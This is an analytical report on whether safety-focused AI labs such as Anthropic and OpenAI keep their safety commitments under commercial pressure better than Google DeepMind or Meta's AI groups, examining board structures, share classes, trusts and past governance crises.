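# Whether safety-focused AI labs keep their priorities under pressure, compared with the AI divisions of Alphabet and Meta

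## What fragility means here, and which organisations are compared

Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that build the most capable AI models, began with a promise to put safety before profit. Safety here means keeping the models from causing serious harm, whether because someone misuses them or because they act in ways their makers did not intend and cannot stop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave that promise as its reason for existing. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit with a similar aim. Two of their largest competitors have different origins and belong to companies that earn most of their revenue from advertising. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta's AI groups are part of the company that owns Facebook and Instagram.

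This report is about what would make a lab like Anthropic stop putting safety first, and whether a team inside Alphabet or Meta would do better or worse. Fragility, the usual word for this worry, covers both organisational failure and mission drift. In organisational failure, a lab loses the money, staff, computing power or independence it needs to carry on. It might go bankrupt, lose its researchers to a rival or be bought by a larger company. In mission drift, the organisation survives, and may even prosper, but its stated priorities stop guiding its decisions. A remedy for one can make the other worse. For example, new investors can keep a lab running, but they expect a return, and the pressure to provide it can weaken the lab's commitment to safety.

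A lab can avoid failure by drifting from its priorities. Suppose a hypothetical lab called Larkfield promises outside testers eight weeks with every new model before release. It has enough cash for five months. A rival releases a comparable model, and Larkfield's biggest customer threatens to switch unless it gets the new version within a month. The managers cut the testing to two weeks, keep the customer and use the contract to raise more money. A year later, Larkfield employs twice as many people, including more safety researchers. The business has not failed, but its managers broke the eight-week rule on the one release where keeping it was expensive. If they had kept the rule, the lab might have closed with its priorities intact. The managers could argue that a closed lab protects nobody, and they might be right, but the same argument would apply equally well to the next release and the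 ones after it.

Larkfield is an independent lab, meaning no larger company owns it as a subsidiary, though suppliers and rivals may hold shares. An in-house AI division, which a larger company owns and runs, faces the same two dangers in another form. It will not go bankrupt while the parent keeps funding it, but the parent's executives can merge it, cut its computing power or close it, and the loss may barely affect the parent. Drift can also be harder to see in a division, because when a safety researcher loses an argument with a product manager, the dispute stays inside the company.

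Drift is how far an organisation has moved from its own starting point, so a company that promised little cannot drift far. A lab that has drifted further than a rival may still be more careful today. Even with two weeks of outside testing, Larkfield would be doing more than a rival that never let testers in.

### The four organisations

**Anthropic.** Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually followed, including his sister Daniela, according to Contrary Research. A founder quoted by the same site said the group believed that more computing power would keep making models better, almost without limit, and that the models would also need "something in addition to just scaling the models up", namely alignment or safety. So the people who set up Anthropic in 2021 wanted to build powerful AI, but with more care.

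Anthropic is not a subsidiary of another company, but it is far from independent. It sells access to Claude, largely to businesses. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% on that day, all in non-voting stock. Both also rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models for a fee and sell competing models. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023.

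Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh more than shareholders' returns. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, says they must balance those returns against the interests of people the company materially affects and against a stated purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run. The duty to balance these interests does not require directors to put safety first. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) calls Anthropic's legal status a bigger deal than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation or Google's old motto "Don't be evil", and says some investors might value the stock lower because of it. The comparison with OpenAI is doubtful, since OpenAI's business has had the same legal form since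 2025.

**OpenAI** began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for larger models. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. At that point the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%.

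OpenAI earns money from subscriptions, business customers and, increasingly, advertising. Its revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. But *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that revenue at the end of November was running at about $50 billion a year, much the same as two months earlier and some 20% below the company's internal expectations. According to InternetUA's *OpenAI шукає нові джерела прибутку на тлі уповільнення зростання доходів* (2026), finance chief Sarah Friar put advertising revenue at $3 billion a year, up from a figure of $2 billion given less than a month earlier, but warned that the new figure was extrapolated from Cyber Monday alone. Even at $3 billion,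 advertising is only around 6% of revenue, but OpenAI no longer quite fits a contrast between independent labs that sell software and in-house divisions funded by advertising.

**Google DeepMind.** Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google's other main AI research group in 2023, after DeepMind had failed to win more independence. The division builds the Gemini models and describes its aim as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Alphabet owns all of it and does not report its results separately, so its resources have to be judged from Alphabet's accounts. According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Alphabet took in $127.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026. About half of that, $63.35 billion, came from search and related advertising. Another $30.71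 billion came from Google Cloud, whose revenue doubled in a year because of demand for AI from businesses, the same customers Anthropic depends on. Alphabet's operating profit for the quarter was $40.58 billion, more than twice Anthropic's total revenue.

**Meta's AI groups.** Meta, then called Facebook, opened an AI research laboratory in 2013 under the computer scientist Yann LeCun. In 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reorganised its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs. Nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising. For years Meta stood out for giving away the weights of its Llama models, the numbers that make up a trained model, and its executives defended this openness partly on safety grounds. Zuckerberg has also written that more powerful AI will raise new safety concerns. But Meta has never promised to put safety ahead of profit, so it is a useful comparison for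 labs that could drift from such a promise.

Zuckerberg controls Meta through special voting shares, which carry a far larger proportion of the votes than of the company's economic value. Alphabet's founders hold such shares too, and Anthropic's founders have a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. These shares free their holders from other shareholders' control, which may help or harm safety depending on what the holders want.

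A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what safeguards each one requires. A typical framework names an ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it, and lists the protections that must be in place before a model that crosses the threshold goes on sale. The company writes the policy, runs or commissions most of the tests, and can revise the text. A safety team is the staff whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the risks of the company's own models. The team's influence depends less on its size than on whether others have to wait for its answer before going ahead.

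| Organisation | Type | Who can replace those in charge | First frontier safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent lab | A trust without a financial stake, for four of seven directors; the founders, in effect, for the other three | Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 |
| OpenAI | Independent lab | The OpenAI Foundation, for every director | Preparedness Framework, 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | In-house AI division | Alphabet's management | Frontier Safety Framework, 2024 |
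| Meta's AI groups | In-house AI division | Mark Zuckerberg | Frontier AI Framework, 2025 |

### Telling drift from an honest change of mind

All four companies should sometimes change their policies, so a rewritten policy is not drift in itself. A rule that made sense for the models of 2021 may be useless for those of 2026, or may take up staff time that would do more good elsewhere.

The most informative evidence comes from occasions when keeping a safety commitment would mean losing revenue, speed, staff or government favour. Larkfield may have honoured its eight-week rule on six earlier releases, but if no customer was waiting, those releases tell us little about what its managers would do under pressure. The stock market has just made one of these losses easier to see. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Roberto Tallarita of Harvard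 Law School predicted that safety decisions that hurt profits would move Anthropic's share price and give investors a reason to press the company.

At the listing ceremony, NPR reported, Amodei made a pledge against which Anthropic's later conduct can be judged. He said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe and under human control, and added, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure." Mowshowitz, reading the S-1 three weeks earlier, had found a more conditional commitment. On that reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but will slow the general pace of development only if the whole industry does, and it expects to lose to rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research. The two positions are compatible if the pledge is about confidence in each Anthropic model and the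 condition is about the race as a whole. They would conflict if a rival were months ahead and Anthropic's own testers were still unsure. If Anthropic then released the model, critics would cite the speech as evidence of a broken pledge, and the company's lawyers would defend the release by pointing to the S-1.

Outsiders can't easily interpret how a company acts when its safety priorities conflict with its commercial interests. A reputation for caution attracts some customers and recruits, so a refusal that appears to lose a company money may bring some of it back. Companies also have a strong incentive to publicise the times they keep to their priorities, and the public may never learn about the times they quietly abandon them.

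A second clue is whether the reasons for a change came before the pressure to make it. If Larkfield had published a study in March showing that two weeks of testing catch the same faults as eight, and the impatient customer had turned up in June, the shorter period would look like something Larkfield had learned. The same study published in July would look like an excuse. Timing alone proves nothing, because managers can foresee pressure and prepare a justification, but reasons given beforehand give outsiders something to check the decision against.

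It also matters who knew of the change in time to object, had the authority to stop it and would not have lost by doing so. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that at OpenAI an internal group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. A committee of the Foundation can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own thresholds. At Anthropic the final say is less clear. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that the prospectus seemed to contain no explicit rule sending such decisions to the board. Even people with formal authority may not use it, or may use it and fail, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023 when they dismissed their chief executive and had to take him back within days. In an in-house division,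 the likely objectors work for the parent company, and the directors who could overrule its executives must also consider its search engine or social network.

### Four histories and no control case

The comparison rests on a handful of company histories, because nobody can rerun the past five years with Anthropic as a division of Google, or with DeepMind still independent, to see which version kept its promises. These histories are also connected. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Google competes with Anthropic, supplies it and owns part of it. A price cut or new model at any of the four companies changes the pressure on the other three.

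People who worried about safety chose unusual legal forms, so if Anthropic behaves more carefully than Meta, the reason may be its legal form or its people, and comparing the two companies cannot separate them. The sample also leaves out any lab that kept its promises but failed before it became important, which makes the survivors' strategies look better than they are. The record is also short. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic had been a listed company for barely two weeks, and Tallarita's warning about its share price is still a forecast.

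## The view that legal structure can protect a lab's mission

The law can prevent directors of an ordinary company from turning down money for the public's sake. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders, because he had offered far more than their advisers said the company was worth. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the effect on the public alongside the price.

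The legal form makes less difference in everyday business. American courts seldom second-guess directors who delay a product, even in ordinary companies, because a board can nearly always defend caution as good for shareholders in the long run. Courts are stricter once a company is up for sale. Public benefit status therefore helps most against a very large takeover offer, which could otherwise end a lab's independence.

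Directors' freedom to refuse matters little if they don't want to use it, and directors chosen by investors will probably decide much as the investors would. Anthropic tries to address this with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees who choose most of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an arrangement meant to insulate the trustees from financial interest, so that they can balance the public's interests with those of stockholders.

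On this view, each of the two devices protects the board where the other doesn't. An investor who wanted Anthropic to release a model against its testers' advice might threaten to sue the directors. But according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which retells a TechCrunch report, the company's legal status protects a board that puts AI safety ahead of shareholder value. The investor might then try to vote the directors out, but outside shareholders can't elect any of them without the founders' help. Ortutay notes that Google, by contrast, put its promise not to be evil in its 2004 prospectus, where the promise had no legal force.

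### Who votes on what at Anthropic

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it had five classes of share, and three of them exist only to give someone a vote.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General shareholder matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven founders own | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
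| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of four of the seven directors, with a check on one of them | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, plus Anthropic's public benefit fund | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The founders' share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, which covers shareholder proposals and the election of three directors. Anthropic can therefore sell any number of new Class A shares without weakening the founders' majority. A founder could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say over that majority, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. All seven founders have promised to give away 80%.

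However, at least four of the seven founders must agree on how to cast the Class F vote, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If no majority forms, the Class F vote is split in the same proportions as the Class A vote, so ordinary shareholders decide the outcome. A serious quarrel between the founders would therefore give outside investors the control that the Class F share is meant to deny them.

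Founder control of this kind is common. Lichtenberg cites figures from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. The Class T share is new in that its holders can't profit from it or sell it.

### How many directors the trust chooses

Published accounts differ by one on how many of the seven directors the trust can choose. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, puts the number at four, as does Stokel-Walker. Ortutay, writing for the Associated Press, reports that the trust chooses three outright and the general vote fills another three seats. In that account, the trust also nominates the seventh director but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person.

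Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus that the Class T directors will together make up a majority of the seven-member board, so they must number at least four. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, also counts four from the final version of the prospectus, with an extra approval for one of them. According to 凤凰网, that director holds a "designated" seat, and the nominating committee can refuse when the trustees nominate someone for it or try to remove its holder without alleging misconduct. If the committee refuses, Anthropic's employees vote on the decision.

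So the Associated Press is right that the trust has full discretion over only three seats, but a refusal by the committee is not final. Such a refusal is one of the limited cases in which the employees' Class E shares are used. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these shares in September as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

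Ortutay reports that the founders will probably control the nominating committee. They can sit on it because Nasdaq, which normally requires a listed company to have an independent nominating committee, exempts a "controlled company". Anthropic counts as one because the trust has power over its board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, found that Anthropic was using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The trust's majority therefore allows a founder to help challenge the trust's choice of director.

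Bilanz also says the trust can block important company decisions. The charter that applied before the listing suggests a less direct power. It required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) presumes that this notice was meant to let the trust act through its directors.

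### A disputed release, vote by vote

If the founders wanted to release a new model and the trustees objected, the trustees would have no vote on the release. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus explicitly excludes daily management and strategy from their authority, so they would have to work through the directors. It is unclear whether management must bring such a decision to the board. This example assumes that management does so, that all seven seats are full, and that the three directors the founders can elect favour release.

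The structure works as its designers intended if all four of the trust's directors vote against the release, which then fails by four votes to three. The founders' 50.1% doesn't help them, because it elects only the three directors who already side with them, and generally only the trust can remove the other four.

If the director in the designated seat sides with the founders, the release passes four to three. The trustees could try to remove that director, but the nominating committee could refuse and call a staff vote. If the employees backed the founders, the director would stay and the model would be released. Otherwise, the director would leave, and the board would be split three to three. The trustees would then have to nominate a successor, and the committee could object again and call a second staff vote.

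If one of the trust's other three directors voted for release instead, the count would again be four to three, but the trustees could replace that director on their own authority. They would still have to find a replacement quickly. By the time a reshaped board withdrew the model from sale a few weeks later, the model might already have caused harm that the board could not undo.

The director in the designated seat casts the seventh vote, and the employees choose that director when the trustees and the committee disagree. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Their veto formally covers only one seat, but that seat decides the vote when the other six directors split evenly.

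In late October 2026, just before the listing, Anthropic's board had six directors, one short of a full board. Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital held seats that shareholders fill. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, according to loops.

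The trust had held the right to fill four seats since February, and it appointed Narasimhan in April. Its directors therefore made up a majority for at most a few weeks between February and late October. Under the old charter the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided a three-to-three dispute over a release. If the new charter keeps that rule, the founders get the decision when a trust seat is empty. The trustees may have had good reasons to take their time choosing a successor, but they left their most important power partly unused for at least five months.

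### Who can change or end the trust

Early critics worried more about shareholders than about the founders. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account of the trust's design, called the trust a "modest experiment" and set out three ways to amend its terms. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders or, until the trust gained its majority on the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could also impose a change without the trustees' consent, as "a kind of failsafe" against them. The majority required would grow over time as the company's technology became more powerful.

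*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized this last route. Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the trust could do anything that shareholders disliked. The complaint still applied in October 2026, when loops found nothing in the company's charter that let shareholders override the trust and concluded that any such rule must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Bilanz made a similar complaint about undisclosed rules four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus.

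The filing clarified that the trust's power lasts until 85% of ordinary shareholders vote to end it, or until the trust gives it up with the board's approval, according to 凤凰网. By Lichtenberg's figures, the seven founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. Investors who wanted to abolish the trust against the founders' wishes would therefore need the support of nearly all the other shareholders. The founders' stakes will shrink as they give shares away, but for now the shareholder revolt that worried early critics is unlikely.

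The founders' control could end much sooner. Their Class F share disappears if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days, and ten years after the listing they can choose to give it up. KSL reports that the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so an outside shareholder couldn't replace every director at one meeting. The Class T share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the Class F share is gone. Even if the Class T share passed to someone with no interest in the mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose.

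### OpenAI's directors used their power and lost

On paper, OpenAI's directors had more power in 2023 than Anthropic's trustees have now. They sat on the board of a nonprofit that controlled the business, and they had no duty to maximise investors' returns. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board. On 17 November 2023 the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but they gave the staff and the public few details.

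Investors pressed for Altman's return. Microsoft offered jobs to him and any colleagues who wanted to follow, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. They were motivated by loyalty to Altman and probably also by money, because OpenAI had been preparing to let employees sell some of their shares. Altman was back four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

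Nobody had the legal right to overrule those directors, but they gave way because the company they controlled was about to lose the researchers its value depended on. If nearly all of them had moved to Microsoft, the nonprofit would have kept its charter and its computers, but the work it was meant to supervise would have continued inside a much larger company.

An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal, although many people saw the episode as a defeat of safety by profit. Stokel-Walker adds that exactly what happened is still disputed three years later. The case is therefore good evidence about the limits of a board's power to dismiss a popular chief executive, but weaker evidence about what would happen if directors stopped a dangerous release and published the test results behind their decision. Staff who read those results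 might side with the directors.

凤凰网 notes that Anthropic seems to have turned the kind of staff power that brought Altman back into a formal rule. Employees can object in an orderly way by voting over the designated seat, which may be better than a mass resignation, but the threat of resignation remains. If the trust's directors formed a majority and dismissed Dario Amodei, employees would have no formal vote on the dismissal, but they could still threaten to resign, as OpenAI's staff did.

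### What OpenAI changed in 2025

When OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. Under an earlier plan, the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants and had little control over the company. The final arrangement lets the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoint and remove the company's directors, a right that OpenAI recorded in a memorandum with California's attorney general. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement offers stronger protection than the earlier proposals.

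The memorandum also covers the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release or require changes to safety procedures. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power. To stop the disputed release above, they would have had to win a board vote or replace directors, while OpenAI's committee could have refused it directly. Because OpenAI made these commitments to a state official, someone outside the company has grounds to complain if it breaks them.

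However, OpenAI's overseers are less detached from the business than Anthropic's. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, so removing the company's directors would often mean removing themselves. "It's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," Aprill said of them. The Foundation also owns 26% of OpenAI, while Anthropic's trust has no such stake. A delay that cut OpenAI's value would therefore leave the Foundation with less money for its charitable work.

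OpenAI has taken some steps to separate safety oversight from responsibility for the company's results. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board as a nonvoting observer. At least two people can therefore question a release without being responsible for the company's results. But a committee can halt only what it hears about in time, and Aprill warned that outsiders struggle to judge how well such companies are run because the law requires the companies to disclose little.

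### Can trustees and directors do the job?

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's reliance on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Frazier thought this could help preserve the mission, because the founders knew what they wanted to protect, or it could cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

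Trustees now choose their own successors by majority vote. Zinner reports that they must notify the board's nominating committee before making an appointment, which gives the founders a chance to comment but apparently no veto. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. These rules make it hard for investors to capture the trustees, but nobody outside the trust can easily replace a trustee who has grown too close to management.

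The trust's membership has changed quickly. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had joined, but by late October he was no longer a trustee. Two of the four trustees serving then had joined since June: Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October (Kahn, 2026). The other two were Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs a global health organisation, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank.

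None of the four is best known for AI safety research, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. A defender could reply that the trustees' main job is to choose directors, which people who have run large institutions may do well. This reply is reasonable for most of the trust's work, but less convincing for a disputed release, where the trustees would have to decide whether to replace a director over a technical judgement they might not be able to check themselves.

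The trustees' distance from daily decisions is a separate weakness. Gadinis told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with the directors "will have to go through the effort of removing directors" and might not be able to remove a majority. Boards never see most of the choices that make a model safer or more dangerous, such as how long to test it, which warning signs to investigate and how many staff to assign to a problem.

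Anthropic's board does have a safety and risk committee, which should bring some of this closer to the trust. In October its members were Liddell and Narasimhan, both chosen by the trust. When Narasimhan joined the board, Daniela Amodei said in Anthropic's announcement that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. A drug company can't sell a medicine until a regulator approves it, so he at least has experience of working under an outside check. At Anthropic he would have to do some of that checking himself, as one of seven directors.

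Anthropic's stated purpose is so broad that even diligent directors could use it to justify either side of the disputed release. They might hold the model back because it could help someone make a weapon, or release it because it could speed up medical research. The law would probably protect them either way if they had weighed the matter honestly. Delaware's statute also lets only shareholders sue over how a board balances competing interests, so members of the public put at risk by a release could not use it to challenge the decision.

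Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, doubts that people inside the industry will ask the right questions about public benefit. She told Ortutay that Silicon Valley has "echo chambers" where people sincerely believe their work is good for humanity. Trustees from health, finance and physics may partly correct for this, since they are less likely to share the industry's assumptions, but they depend on the company for most of what they know about its models.

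There is also little experience to draw on. Public benefit corporations that listed before Anthropic include the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software maker Veeva Systems. All are far smaller than Anthropic, and none has had to decide whether a product might help cause a catastrophe.

Gadinis is more hopeful about public scrutiny. A listed company has to answer questions from investors, analysts and reporters, and he thinks the resulting incentive to be open could matter as much as anything in Anthropic's corporate structure. Questions about safety will be easier to press if the company's frontier safety framework specifies in advance which test results would stop a release.

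## The view that influence inside a rich parent works better

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and ran it until August 2026, spent years seeking the sort of protection that Anthropic's founders later built for themselves. He failed, and came to believe that he had been asking for the wrong thing. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a biography based on long access to Hassabis, reports his conclusion that safety "isn't about governance structures". In his view, someone who has earned the trust of a company's leaders gets to take part in their decisions, and this is worth more than a board of outsiders.

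Suppose testers find, ten days before launch, that a new model gives real help to someone making a nerve agent. An outside board might learn of it at its next quarterly meeting, from a summary written by the company's own staff. A division head who talks to the parent's chief executive every day could raise it that evening, and the chief executive would know from experience whether this person tends to exaggerate. A delay would cost the parent some revenue, but unlike Larkfield, it would not be five months from running out of cash.

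### DeepMind's attempts to win independence

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for around $650 million, the founders worried about losing their independence. They agreed to the sale because the money would let them do research for years without having to sell anything, and they asked for a safety board to oversee how Google used the results.

The board met once, in August 2015, according to Mallaby. The outsiders Google had invited to help oversee its AI work included Elon Musk, who hosted the meeting at his rocket company, SpaceX, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Four months later Musk helped to found and fund a competitor, OpenAI, and Hoffman was one of its first donors.

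In the same year, Google reorganised under a holding company, Alphabet. Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become a separate company within the group, as Google's self-driving car project soon did under the name Waymo. Alphabet executives, including Ruth Porat, then finance chief, refused. They argued that AI was too important to the group's strategy and that DeepMind, unlike Waymo, had only one customer, Google.

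DeepMind's founders also worked on a plan for a nine-member board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three from outside. If the two companies disagreed, either would have needed the votes of two outsiders to win. Alphabet could have kept funding the lab without being able to give it orders. The outsiders would have mattered about as much as the director in Anthropic's designated seat.

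At a retreat in Scotland in 2017, DeepMind's leaders told staff that they planned to break away from Google. They had some leverage, because Hoffman had pledged $1 billion to support them if they left. Google would have kept DeepMind's code and computers, but it had bought the company largely for its researchers, and many of them might have followed the founders.

The threat was useful without being carried out. By 2018 the two sides had a term sheet, or outline of a deal, that provided for $15 billion of funding over ten years, but it never became a contract. Larry Page, the Google co-founder who had championed the purchase of DeepMind, handed the job of running Alphabet to Sundar Pichai at the end of 2019, and in 2021 DeepMind's leaders told staff that the talks were over.

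It is unclear whether the deal would have made DeepMind safer. It would have given the lab a board that Alphabet could not outvote alone. But DeepMind's British accounts up to 2024 show that it used more than $9.6 billion of Google's capital on operating expenses, nearly two-thirds of the sum in the term sheet. The cost of training leading models has risen steeply since. An independent DeepMind would probably have had to look for outside investors and rent its chips, as Anthropic does. Its directors would have been freer to refuse Alphabet, but they would have had to satisfy those investors.

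### Google's reasons for distrusting outside overseers

Google had another bad experience with outsiders after the safety board of 2015. In 2016 DeepMind set up a panel of independent reviewers for its health business, which handled the records of British hospital patients. The reviewers published their criticisms, including a 2018 warning about monopoly power. Later that year Google took over the health business and the panel closed. The company said a panel designed for a British operation would not suit a global one.

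In March 2019 Google announced an advisory council of eight outsiders to consider the ethics of its AI work. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, saying it could not work as intended in the current environment.

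An executive could reasonably conclude from these cases that outside overseers bring conflicts of interest, bad publicity and political quarrels, though some of the cases are better evidence for this than others. Musk and Hoffman had a conflict of interest that Google could have guarded against with stricter rules for members. The advisory council failed before it had done any work, partly because Google had chosen its members without preparing its own staff. The health panel did its job, which included publishing unwelcome findings. A company that closes such a panel may have good administrative reasons, but it also shows potential reviewers that they can stay only as long as the company tolerates them.

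Hassabis's conclusion goes further than this history supports. The nine-member board never met, so nobody knows whether it would have stopped a dangerous project. The talks showed only that Alphabet would not give up control of a technology it considered vital. OpenAI provides better support for his view, because its directors had the formal power that DeepMind's founders wanted, yet their dismissal of Sam Altman was reversed within a week. Hassabis may also favor the arrangement he was left with because it had made him one of the most powerful people in AI by the time he gave Mallaby his view.

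Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder who took part in the same negotiations, kept more faith in legal structures. After leaving Google, he co-founded Inflection AI in 2022 as a public benefit corporation, and his 2023 book *The Coming Wave* still argued for companies that combine profit with a public purpose. In 2024 Microsoft hired him and most of Inflection's staff. Inflection remained a public benefit corporation but lost nearly everyone who had been building its models. OpenAI's directors had feared a similar outcome a few months earlier.

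### Money, chips and daily access

A rich parent can offer a lab three things that make influence worth having, and the first is money that the parent doesn't expect back soon. All of DeepMind's reported revenue in the five years to 2024, more than $7.8 billion, came from other parts of Alphabet. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) credits Google's cash with letting DeepMind's scientists do basic research with less worry about revenue. DeepMind used that freedom to build AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It gave AlphaFold away to scientists, and the work won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize.

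Hassabis could also turn down business that a lab with five months of cash would have to accept. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) reports that he worked against some efforts that could have brought Alphabet new revenue or a better position in the AI race, though his allies at Google deny that he neglected the business.

Hassabis did not always use this freedom in ways that made AI safer. Around 2019, according to people familiar with the episode, an OpenAI executive proposed that if either lab came close to artificial general intelligence, it should tell the other and the two should work together, so that neither would be tempted to cut corners. Hassabis preferred to carry on alone. He may have had good reasons to doubt that OpenAI would keep the agreement, but no board or outside reviewer could ask him what they were.

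The second advantage is computing power. Alphabet spent $91.4 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*. By August 2026 it had pledged up to $205 billion for the year, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). The $15 billion in the 2018 term sheet, meant to last ten years, would cover about two months of investment at the 2025 rate and less than one month at the 2026 rate. Not all of this spending is for DeepMind, but few independent labs could match even a modest share of it.

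However, DeepMind does not decide alone how Google divides up its chips. Cai reports tension between DeepMind and Google Cloud over the limited supply. When DeepMind uses a chip for a safety experiment, Google Cloud cannot rent it to customers such as Anthropic. Managers in the cloud business expected the new head of DeepMind, whom they knew to be interested in commercial products, to ease these disputes. He might do so by finding more chips or by giving the cloud business more of what it wants.

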